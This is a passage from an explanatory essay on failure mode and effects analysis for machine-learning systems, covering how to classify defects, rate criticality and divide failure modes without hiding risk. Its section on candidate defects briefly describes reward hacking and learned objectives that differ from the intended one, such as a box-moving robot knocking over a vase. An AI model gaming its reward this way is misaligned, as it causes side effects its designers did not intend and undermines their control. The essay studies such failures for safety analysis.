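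| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification or inadequate oversight of training |
| False detection | Poor generalisation | Conditions in use that differ from the training data |

Another row also lists poor generalisation as a cause of wrong classes. An analyst who knew only that a detector generalised poorly could not predict whether it would miss a pedestrian, misclassify one or report one on an empty road.

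Other works reserve the term "failure mode" for what an observer can see, so by their definitions Burton's failure modes are faults. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international vocabulary for software engineering and defines a failure mode as the way a failure manifests. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) classifies flaws in the algorithm, the model's design or the data as faults, and semantically incorrect text as a failure.

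ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, builds on the same kind of chain. A dedicated clause covers the sequence of cause and effect, the classes of root cause and the classification of errors by their impact on safety. Engineers use this chain to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk. As Hawkins explains, each refined requirement must either trace back to a safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or address the possible root causes of an insufficiency and its triggering conditions. Developers must also report the insufficiencies they know of and where in the input space they occur, so that the car's designers can respond to a weakness the developers can't remove, for instance by making the car slow down in fog.

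### Four candidate defects

**Poor generalisation** means that what the model learned works on its training data but not far beyond it. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two agents in a simulation to reach a goal without touching lava. Both succeeded in training but no longer avoided the lava when the researchers moved it slightly.

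**Reliance on a misleading cue** is a more specific diagnosis because it identifies what the model uses. The X-ray models that detected a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung had this defect. Burton attributes some false detections of pedestrians to similar accidental correlations. For example, if most pedestrians in the training images stand on zebra crossings, the detector may report a pedestrian on an empty crossing.

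**Overconfidence** is a mismatch between a model's confidence scores and its accuracy. Burton's standard is that about 80 per cent of detections made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If only 60 per cent are, the model is overconfident. Developers can often correct this with temperature scaling, which rescales the scores without changing the order of the possible answers. A classifier can therefore lose its overconfidence and still make the same mistakes. It is debatable whether this defect is internal. If the model passes its score to the rest of the car, the score is part of the output, and an analyst can list "reports too much confidence" like any other wrong output.

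**A learned objective that differs from the intended one** is mainly a concern for models trained by reward. In an example that Siva Kumar and colleagues quote, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path, because the designers forgot to include the vase in the reward. A model can also learn the wrong objective from a sound reward, if the wrong and intended objectives led to the same behaviour during training.

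The lava agents may be an example of this. They may have learned to avoid lava but recognised it only in its old position, or they may have learned a fixed route that happened to miss it. Moving the lava produces the same result in both cases. If the researchers removed the lava and an agent still took the detour, that would favour the fixed-route explanation. Until someone runs such a test, an analyst who enters "wrong objective" in the worksheet is guessing.

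Some of the insufficiencies in published lists don't cause wrong outputs. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) adopts a definition under which a measurable insufficiency of a trained network causes errors. Its five examples are lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Inefficiency can cause a late output, but a network that nobody can explain may still be right every time. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that lack of explainability is not directly hazardous, although it makes other failures harder to trace. It would be better to record lack of explainability as a limit on the analysis than as a failure mode.

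### When hardware corrupts a weight

Conventional FMEA applies directly to one kind of defect inside a model, the corruption of a stored weight. Weights are the learned numbers that determine a network's output, and computers often store each one as 32 binary digits. Suppose a stray particle flips one digit of a weight of 0.5. If it flips the last digit, the weight changes by about 0.00000006, which will rarely matter. If it flips the most significant digit of the exponent, the weight becomes roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the output may be nonsense.

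An FMEA team can treat the memory cell like the fuel valve. The cell's function is to hold a value, the failure mode is "digit changes", the cause is the particle, and the local effect is a wrong weight. Engineers can estimate the fault's hourly rate, detect it by checking the file against a stored checksum, and fix it by reloading the file. Burton and Hawkins leave such faults to existing standards such as ISO 26262.

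These methods don't work for an insufficiency, because the file is exactly what the developers released. There may also be no faulty part to find, since a reliance on bright clothing can be spread over thousands of weights, each of which is also useful for other things.

### Published lists that mix the levels

Many lists of failure modes for machine learning put outputs, inputs, defects and development mistakes side by side. Siva Kumar and colleagues list 11 kinds of attack and six unintended failures. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes standards for European space projects, offers a taxonomy for use in FMEA. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) present a table they call an AI-FMEA. The next table sorts some entries from each.

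| List | Output or behaviour | Input condition | Defect in the model | Development cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | side effects | common corruptions, such as fog or noise | none listed separately | incomplete testing |
| ECSS | function performed wrongly, or at the wrong time | incorrect value from the previous step | none | none |
| Pan and colleagues | unsupported statements, unsafe actions | drift in the data | brittleness, miscalibration | none |

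Some entries belong in more than one column. In the list by Siva Kumar and colleagues, "reward hacking" covers both a system's unintended behaviour and the reward mismatch that led to it. This is reasonable in a document meant to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary, but it causes trouble in a worksheet.

The two empty cells for ECSS follow from its assumptions. It treats the learned model as the lowest unit of software and assumes that training raises no safety issues of its own. But its lunar lander example conflicts with the assumption about training. In the example, a model estimates the distance to the surface to time the firing of the lander's boosters. If they fire too late, the lander crashes, and if they fire too early, it wastes fuel. One cause that ECSS suggests for such mistiming is that the training data underrepresented some input values. This is a safety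 issue in training and belongs in the cause column.

ECSS also lists faulty inputs as failure modes. If a wrong value from the lander's sensor makes the model miscalculate the distance, an analyst could record the event as an incorrect input, a wrongly performed function, or both. The car industry's handbook avoids this ambiguity by attributing the bad input to the preceding function.

In the AI-FMEA, an internal property can be listed as either a failure mode or a cause. Pan and colleagues list brittleness, meaning sensitivity to small changes, as a failure mode and reliance on surface cues as one of its causes, but another analyst could just as well list that reliance as the failure mode. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a failure. If users see the reasoning, or if it is used to authorise an action, it is part of the output and the analyst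 can judge it like any other output. If users see only the answer, the invalid reasoning is a defect without a wrong output. Pan and colleagues caution that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

To see what mixing does to the numbers, suppose a sign detector misses 100 stop signs in a trial, 60 of them in heavy rain because the training images showed hardly any. The worksheet has four lines:

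| Entry in the failure mode column | Misses before retraining | Misses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a stop sign | 100 | 50 |
| Heavy rain | 60 | 10 |
| Poor generalisation | 60 | 10 |
| Incomplete testing | 60 | 10 |
| Total of the lines | 280 | 80 |

Retraining on rainy images cuts the number of misses from 100 to 50. But the total of the lines falls by 71 per cent, because three lines count the same rainy misses again. A manager who compared the totals would think the retraining had worked much better than it did.

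Defining failure modes by their causes also makes them harder to rate. In many FMEAs, the team scores occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. The team can measure how often "misses a stop sign" occurs, but "incomplete testing" happened once, before the release, so any occurrence score for it is arbitrary.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, separate the levels better. For an example model that helps doctors find tumours in scans, they list one failure mode, "faulty model prediction", with three causes. Their scores are only illustrative.

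| Cause of the faulty prediction | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

With this layout, a clinic can see which cause deserves attention without counting any prediction twice. But the severity scores suggest that the single failure mode is too broad. Severity should depend on the effect, and Mercolli and colleagues score hardware failure lower because they expect it mainly to delay treatment. A delay suggests that the model produced no output, which should be a separate failure mode from "misses a tumour".

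### How well anyone can identify the defect

An internal defect is only useful as a failure mode if two competent analysts would find the same one. A test can measure a weakness without identifying its mechanism. In Hawkins's example, the chosen sign detector met the required score of 0.90 until the simulated haze reached 0.5 on the testers' scale. This shows how much haze the detector tolerates, but not which part of its processing fails in thicker haze.

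Burton treats methods for inspecting the inside of a model only as a supplement to other evidence, because they may not directly measure the properties that lead to errors. A heat map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the output. If it highlights the drain in a chest X-ray, developers have a hypothesis to test.

Developers can test whether a model relies on a particular feature by changing the input, without examining the network's internals. Suppose a model finds 180 of 200 collapsed lungs in X-rays that show a drain. After the developers edit out the drains, it finds only 110. The editing itself might have caused the drop, so they also erase a patch of the same size elsewhere in each original image, and the model finds 176. This is good evidence that the model relies on the drain.

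Researchers can sometimes intervene on the mechanism itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied why Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invents facts. They identified patterns of internal activity that make the model decline a question by default, and others that suppress this refusal when a name is familiar. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it didn't know. They then artificially activated the patterns for a known answer, and the model claimed that he plays chess.

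This supports an internal failure mode in which a model treats a name as familiar and so fails to decline a question whose answer it doesn't know. But the researchers produced this error themselves, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can cause invented answers, not what share of them it causes in ordinary use. They also traced the mechanism in a simplified substitute for the model that captures only part of its computation, and they reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An FMEA team could use such a result for the errors it explains, but it couldn't expect to fill a whole worksheet this way.

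### Separate columns for cause, condition and output

Much of the dispute over terms is about which element the analyst is examining, as it was for the valve and its actuator. Manufacturers also carry out process FMEAs, which list the ways a production step can go wrong. Training is the step that produces a model, and an insufficiency is a failure of that step. The missed sign in the rain can therefore appear in three analyses:

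| Event | Car | Detector | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives past a stop sign | failure mode | effect | |
| Detector does not report the sign | cause | failure mode | effect |
| Model has not learned to recognise signs in heavy rain | | cause | failure mode |
| Training images include hardly any heavy rain | | | cause |

Burton's use of the term fits the last column, and the definitions based on outputs fit the column before it. Mercolli and colleagues shift levels in the same way, listing a faulty output as the effect in their table for the model and as a cause in their table for the doctors who interpret the scan.

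The rain itself has no row, because it is neither a defect nor an output. It needs a column for triggering conditions. A worksheet for learned models could then look like this:

| Failure mode | Triggering condition | Defect in the model | Origin of the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a stop sign | heavy rain | poor generalisation | hardly any training images of rain |
| Misses a collapsed lung | patient without a drain | reliance on the drain | drains in most training X-rays of the condition |
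| Knocks over a vase | vase in the robot's path | objective that ignores the vase | reward only for moving the box |
| Reports a sign on an empty road | input for which the weight matters | corrupted weight | memory fault during use |

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a similar division for hospital incident reviews, with separate fields for the trigger, the mechanism, the effect on care and the corrective action. It treats the classification as provisional, which also seems right for the third column above. If nobody has tested the supposed defect, the team should write "unknown" or mark the entry as a hypothesis, and can still use the rest of the row.

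When several conditions act together, separate columns don't determine how many failures to attribute to each. Suppose a detector misses 30 signs that are both wet and half hidden by branches, but none that are only wet or only half hidden. Any split of the 30 misses between rain and branches would be arbitrary, so the team has to record the combination.

The columns also don't determine how far back to trace the origin. Perhaps the developers had few images of rain because they collected their data in summer, and they did that because of a deadline. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) traces insufficiencies back to complexity and uncertainty in the environment, the observations and the system itself. That may be true, but a team can't act on an entry like "the world is complex", so it can reasonably stop at the earliest cause it has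 the power to change.

Defects that have not yet caused an error are harder to classify. Suppose a hospital uses the X-ray model only on a ward where every patient with a collapsed lung already has a drain. The model may perform perfectly there, so an analyst who counts wrong outputs would record no failure mode. If the hospital moves the model to the emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, it may miss many collapsed lungs. Since FMEA is meant to predict failures, the team should list the missed diagnosis now, with the move as its triggering condition. However, the team can only do this if someone has found the defect.

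## How finely failure modes are divided and what that changes

A team that sorts wrong outputs by kind, condition or cause still has to decide how many failure modes to list in the table. It could list every missed No Entry sign under one failure mode, or list misses at night separately. The detector misses the same signs either way, but the choice can determine whether anyone has to fix the detector.

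### One detector in three conditions

In this invented example, a sign detector misses the sign in 2 per cent of the images that contain one. The company's rules require the team to act on any failure mode that affects more than 1.5 per cent of all images. (The example counts images to keep the arithmetic simple, although whole approaches would be a better unit.)

| Condition | Share of images | Miss rate in the condition | Contribution to the overall rate | Misses in 10,000 images |
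|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 40 |
| Daytime rain | 15% | 4% | 0.6 points | 60 |
| Night | 5% | 20% | 1.0 points | 100 |
| All | 100% | 2% | 2.0 points | 200 |

Counted as one failure mode, "misses a sign" affects 2 per cent of images and exceeds the limit. Dividing it into three failure modes, which affect 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 per cent of images, brings each one within the limit, so nobody has to act even though the detector has not improved.

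If the limit applies to the miss rate within each condition, splitting has the opposite effect. The overall rate is an average of the three rates, weighted by their shares of images, so at least one must equal or exceed it. Here, rain and night would both exceed a limit of 1.5 per cent. The rule "act above 1.5 per cent" can therefore require one action, none or two, depending on how the team divides the misses and what the percentage refers to.

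Developers can use each condition's contribution to the total to see where the misses come from. Halving the miss rate at night would prevent 50 misses in 10,000 images, more than removing every miss in dry daylight would. A crew can use the miss rate within a condition to know what to expect. At an airport with few night flights, night would contribute much less to the total, but the detector would still miss the sign in one night image in five.

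### The criticality formula

The Department of Defense's standard contains a measure that splitting need not change. For each failure mode, the analyst calculates a criticality number:

*C* = β · α · λ · *t*.

λ is the failure rate of the whole part and *t* is the operating time or number of operating cycles, so λ*t* is the expected number of failures. α is the share of those failures that belong to this failure mode. β is the probability that such a failure leads to a loss of the stated severity. The analyst then adds up the criticality numbers of all the part's failure modes in the same severity class, which gives the expected number of losses of that severity.

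For the sign detector, let each image be one operating cycle. With λ = 0.02 and *t* = 10,000, the team expects 200 misses. Suppose 1 in 100 misses leads to a serious incident, whatever the condition. As one failure mode, the misses have a criticality of 0.01 × 1 × 200 = 2. As three, with α equal to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, they have criticalities of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, which also add up to 2. Any other division gives the same total, because the Department of Defense requires the values of α to add up to one when the list of failure modes is complete:

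Σ β · α · λ · *t* = β · λ · *t* · Σ α = β · λ · *t*.

This requirement also helps analysts notice overlapping lines, because the shares then add up to more than one.

The calculation is harder if β varies. At night, the crew are less likely to notice the sign themselves, so suppose 3 per cent of night misses lead to a serious incident, compared with 0.5 per cent of other misses. The three lines then have criticalities of 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, for a total of 3.5. A single line gives the same total only if the analyst uses the average β weighted by the number of misses, 1.75 per cent. Using the night value for every miss gives 6, and using the daytime value gives 1. Separate lines help here because people can judge the danger of a night miss more easily than they can average it with the danger in other conditions. The Department of Defense treats β as the analyst's judgement and offers only broad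 bands for it, and all the values in this example fall in the same band, "possible loss". The Department also advises analysts to use criticality numbers only to set relative priorities.

If the effects belong to different severity classes, splitting a failure mode moves some of its criticality from one class to another. This corrects the analysis if, for example, a miss in daylight only delays the aircraft.

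For parts without failure rates, the standard offers a qualitative method that is much more sensitive to how finely failure modes are divided. The analyst rates each failure mode by its share of the part's total failure probability. A share above 20 per cent is "frequent", 1 to 10 per cent is "occasional", and below 0.1 per cent is "extremely unlikely". If missed signs are the detector's only failures, a single entry for them is "frequent". Twelve equal entries would have about 8 per cent each and be "occasional", and 2,000 equal entries would be "extremely unlikely". The analyst then plots these ratings against severity in a criticality matrix to decide what to correct first, so a finer division makes every entry look less urgent.

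### Ratings that do not add up

The risk priority number has a similar problem because it multiplies ratings instead of frequencies. Mercolli and colleagues use an occurrence scale that runs from 1 for frequencies below 0.01 per cent to 10 for those above 5 per cent. Suppose the team assigns a 6 to frequencies up to 0.5 per cent, 7 up to 1 per cent, 8 up to 2 per cent and 9 up to 5 per cent. It rates every miss 8 for severity and 5 for difficulty of detection, and must act on any risk priority number above 300.

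| Line | Occurrence, as a share of all images | Risk priority number | Occurrence, as a rate in the condition | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | 8 | 320 | 8 | 320 |
| Dry daylight | 6 | 240 | 6 | 240 |
| Daytime rain | 7 | 280 | 9 | 360 |
| Night | 7 | 280 | 10 | 400 |

If the team rates misses as a share of all images, it has to act on the single line but on none of the three separate lines. If it uses the rates within each condition, it has to act on rain and night. The first method also gives rain and night the same number, although the detector misses 60 signs in one condition and 100 in the other.

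Adding up the lines doesn't solve the problem, because the three numbers in the third column total 800, two and a half times the number for the single line. On a scale like this one, halving a frequency typically lowers its rating by only about one point, so splitting a failure mode into two that are each half as frequent gives a much higher total.

Mercolli and colleagues' worksheets show why ratings are hard to merge. In the table for the model, the three causes of a faulty prediction have occurrence ratings of 1, 3 and 2. In the table for the doctors who interpret the scan, "faulty ML output" is one line with a rating of 6. If each step on the scale multiplies the frequency by roughly the same factor, the three causes together would rate only about 4. The second table may allow for other causes, such as faulty data transfer, but a clinic still could not work out the merged rating from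 the separate ones. Mercolli and colleagues also question whether multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings is meaningful.

### Situations described too finely

Car engineers can run into the same problem when they decide how rigorously to develop a system. Under ISO 26262, they pair each hazard, such as the headlights going out, with the situations in which it could hurt someone. They then rate each pair for severity, exposure (how common the situation is) and controllability (how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid harm). The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which ranges from A to D (the strictest). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the sum of the three class numbers determines the level: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums require no ASIL.

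Kemmann's doctoral thesis on this kind of analysis reproduces the exposure classes for situations measured by duration. A situation is in class 4 if it takes up more than 10 per cent of operating time, class 3 if 1 to 10 per cent, and class 2 if less than 1 per cent. Suppose a car spends 12 per cent of its operating time on unlit roads at night, and losing its headlights there is in the highest class, 3, for both severity and controllability.

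| How the analyst lists the situation | Time in each situation | Exposure class | Resulting ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit road at night | 12% | 4 | D |
| The same, listed separately for each day of the week | 1.7% | 3 | C |
| The same, also divided into northbound and southbound | 0.9% | 2 | B |

The car and the roads are the same in every row, but the required level falls by two steps.

ISO 26262 contains a safeguard against this. The 2011 edition, as quoted by Kemmann, requires engineers to ensure that the level of detail in their list of situations "does not lead to an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". (The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is due for revision.) Kemmann interprets this to mean that a situation should include only the conditions necessary for the hazard to become an accident. Darkness is necessary for the loss of headlights to cause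 a crash, but the day of the week is not. Kemmann criticises an earlier method because its more precise situations tended to produce lower ASILs without any argument that the extra detail was necessary.

The word "inappropriate" leaves a lot to the engineers' judgement, and Kemmann found no earlier work that explained which details are necessary. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) mentions a catalogue in which the German car industry association, VDA, assigns exposure classes to standard situations, which can save a team from inventing its own. The same paper uses the hazardous event with the highest ASIL to represent a cluster of events. That is sensible for events that really differ, but it can't fix a bad split, because if seven headlight events are each at level C, the highest level among them is still C.

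Even necessary details in a scenario can lower its ASIL too far. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) examines emergency manoeuvres for rare and dangerous events. Some of the scenarios are so uncommon that they need only ASIL A or no ASIL at all. The paper concludes that these levels can't determine the safety goals of a system designed for such events.

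### Limits on the total

Applying the limit to the sum of the lines is more reliable. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. They object that ISO 26262 implicitly accepts the same risk for every hazard, however many hazards there are. A requirement that the system be safer than human drivers applies to the sum of all the risks, so they limit the total risk and give each scenario a share of it.

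In one set of illustrative figures, human drivers cause ten deaths in a billion hours. A scenario in which a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane gets an allowance of one death in a billion hours. Ten scenarios with that allowance would together make the system as dangerous as human drivers, although each would look acceptable by itself.

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a similar scheme for automated vehicles. Society or the manufacturer first sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as deaths or severe injuries. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types that don't overlap and leave nothing out. For each class of consequence, the types together must stay within the maximum:

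Σ (frequency of that consequence from each incident type) < maximum frequency.

Under this rule, the sign detector is over budget however its failures are divided, because 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 add up to 2.0, which is above 1.5. If the team allotted 0.3 points to dry daylight, 0.5 to rain and 0.7 to night, all three would be over budget. Any other allotment that adds up to 1.5 would still leave at least one of them over.

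Warg and colleagues also doubt that exposure is a fixed input for an automated car, since the car's own decisions affect it. A car that keeps a longer following distance, for example, needs to brake hard less often. If the limit is set on the frequency of the harm itself, such caution counts toward meeting it, and engineers don't have to list every situation the car might avoid.

### Fewer images for each line

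Each split leaves less evidence for each failure mode. Suppose the team tests the detector on 10,000 images in the proportions given above, and treats them as independent. The detector misses 100 of the 500 night images, so its estimated miss rate at night is 20 per cent, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. If the team divides the night images into ten equal groups, each has only 50 images and about ten misses, and the margin grows to about 11 points. The team could then hardly tell a group with a true miss rate of 15 per cent from one with 25 per cent.

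A small group without any misses can be even more misleading. A region that makes up 0.5 per cent of use has 50 of the 10,000 test images. If the detector misses none of them, its true miss rate there could still be as high as about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, three times the overall rate. To show that the rate is below 2 per cent, the team would need about 150 images from the region without a miss. It could collect 30,000 images at random or photograph 150 signs in the right conditions. The second method takes much less work, but the team must then estimate the region's share of use from other data, because the region is overrepresented in the test set.

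Combining upper limits for many small regions also wastes evidence. If a detector missed nothing in 10,000 images, the team could put its overall miss rate below 0.03 per cent. If the team instead divided the images into 200 regions of 50 and calculated a limit for each, every limit would be about 6 per cent, and so would their weighted average, which is 200 times the limit for the whole set.

Dividing a system into components can have the opposite effect. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers who tested only the whole system would need about 100,000 successful stops to support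 the same estimate.

But the assumption of independence may hold only within a condition, which is a good reason to keep conditions apart. Suppose an aircraft has two sign detectors with the miss rates in the first table, and a warning fails only if both miss the sign. Multiplying the overall rates gives 2 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.04 per cent. If the detectors fail independently within each condition, the correct figure is

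0.80 × 0.005² + 0.15 × 0.04² + 0.05 × 0.20² = 0.00226,

or about 0.23 per cent, which is more than five times as high. Both detectors do badly at night, and the overall rates conceal this. Werling and colleagues recommend either cautious estimates or a division into narrower scenarios when several probabilities depend on the same factor.

### Rare dangers and small groups

A single line can also hide a rare condition with a severe effect. Suppose 1 per cent of the images show signs that guard a runway, and the detector misses 10 per cent of those signs. In 10,000 images, ten of the 200 misses are at runways, where an aircraft could collide with another. The other 190 lead at worst to a wrong turn and a delay. If the team grades a single line by its worst consequence, it treats all 200 misses as potentially fatal. The developers could then halve the number of misses and report progress without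 correcting any of the ten at runways.

An average can hide failures on one group of people in the same way. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of the pedestrians a car meets. The car's detector misses 30 per cent of them and 2 per cent of everyone else, or 2.3 per cent overall. After an update, it misses 60 per cent of wheelchair users and 1.5 per cent of other pedestrians. The overall miss rate falls to 2.1 per cent, so a team that looks only at that figure would release the update.

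A limit on the total miss rate doesn't protect this group either. Wheelchair users contribute 0.3 points to the total before the update and 0.6 points after it, much less than other pedestrians, because there are few of them. But each wheelchair user who crosses in front of the car faces the full 60 per cent miss rate. The team therefore also needs a separate limit on the miss rate for such a group.

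### When to split

These examples suggest a rule. Part of a failure mode should get its own line if it differs from the rest in at least one of four ways:

- its effect is more or less severe, or more or less likely to follow;
- it has a different cause;
- it needs a different remedy;
- it affects people for whom the team has set a separate limit.

Otherwise the team should keep the misses together. If it does divide them, the lines must not overlap, and one line should hold the misses that fit none of the others. Each line should state how many test images support it, and the team should set the limit on total misses before dividing them.

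Warg and colleagues apply the first criterion to collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. They suggest separating collisions below 10 kilometres per hour from faster ones if the risk of severe injury rises quickly above that speed, but they think a distinction between 17 and 19 kilometres per hour is probably too fine.

How finely a team should divide failure modes depends on which analysis it is doing. Werling and colleagues leave rain out of their hazard analysis of the whole car when it makes a failure to brake more likely but doesn't change what happens in the collision. In an FMEA of the detector, rain can be worth listing separately because doing so may help the team find a remedy.

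The next table applies the rule to some possible divisions of the sign detector's 200 misses. The details are again invented.

| Proposed split | What differs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Night from day | The crew are less likely to see the sign themselves | Split |
| Rain from dry daylight | Drops on the lens cause the misses, and a wiper would prevent them | Split |
| Tuesday nights from other nights | Nothing | Keep together |
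| Runway signs from other signs | A miss can lead to a collision | Split, even with few images |
| Snowy nights from other nights | Nothing known: 50 images, no misses | Keep together and collect more images |
| Unlit taxiways from lit ones at night | 85 misses in 200 images, against 15 in 300 | Split if the crew can treat them differently |

With a single line for night, the airline would have to use the detector on all taxiways after dark or on none. The last split lets it tell crews not to rely on the detector where there are no lights. In the remaining 9,800 images, the detector misses 115 signs, or 1.2 per cent, which is within the limit. The restriction makes the aircraft safer only if the crew have another way to find the signs on unlit taxiways.

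Runway signs appear in all the weather conditions, so a fourth line for them would overlap with the lines for dry daylight, rain and night. The team could divide each line into runway signs and other signs, but that would spread the ten runway misses over as many as three lines. If the effect matters more than the weather, it would be better to put all ten runway misses on one line, list the weather conditions beside it as triggers, and divide only the other 190 misses by condition.

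One weakness of the rule is that a team often learns about a difference in cause only after it has split the results. Nobody may suspect the unlit taxiways until someone compares them with the lit ones. The team can therefore divide its test results as finely as it likes while it looks for causes, then enter only the divisions that meet the rule. Dong and colleagues make a related distinction between testing to find as many errors as possible and testing to estimate reliability. Fine divisions help in finding errors, but a reliability estimate needs a total that doesn't depend on how the results are divided.

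Time also limits how detailed an analysis should be. The Department of Defense advises against taking the analysis below the level needed to identify critical items, and considers a rough analysis finished in time for a design decision more valuable than a detailed one finished late. The work grows especially fast if analysts consider simultaneous failures. Kemmann calculates that a car with 100 functions and one failure mode for each has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. If each function has three failure modes but can fail in only one of those ways at a time, there are about 10⁶⁰.

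Two competent teams may divide the same misses differently. One might separate misses in rain from misses at night because a wiper would help only in rain, while another might group them because it plans to retrain the detector on images of both. If the limit applies to all misses combined, the teams will still agree on whether the detector meets it.
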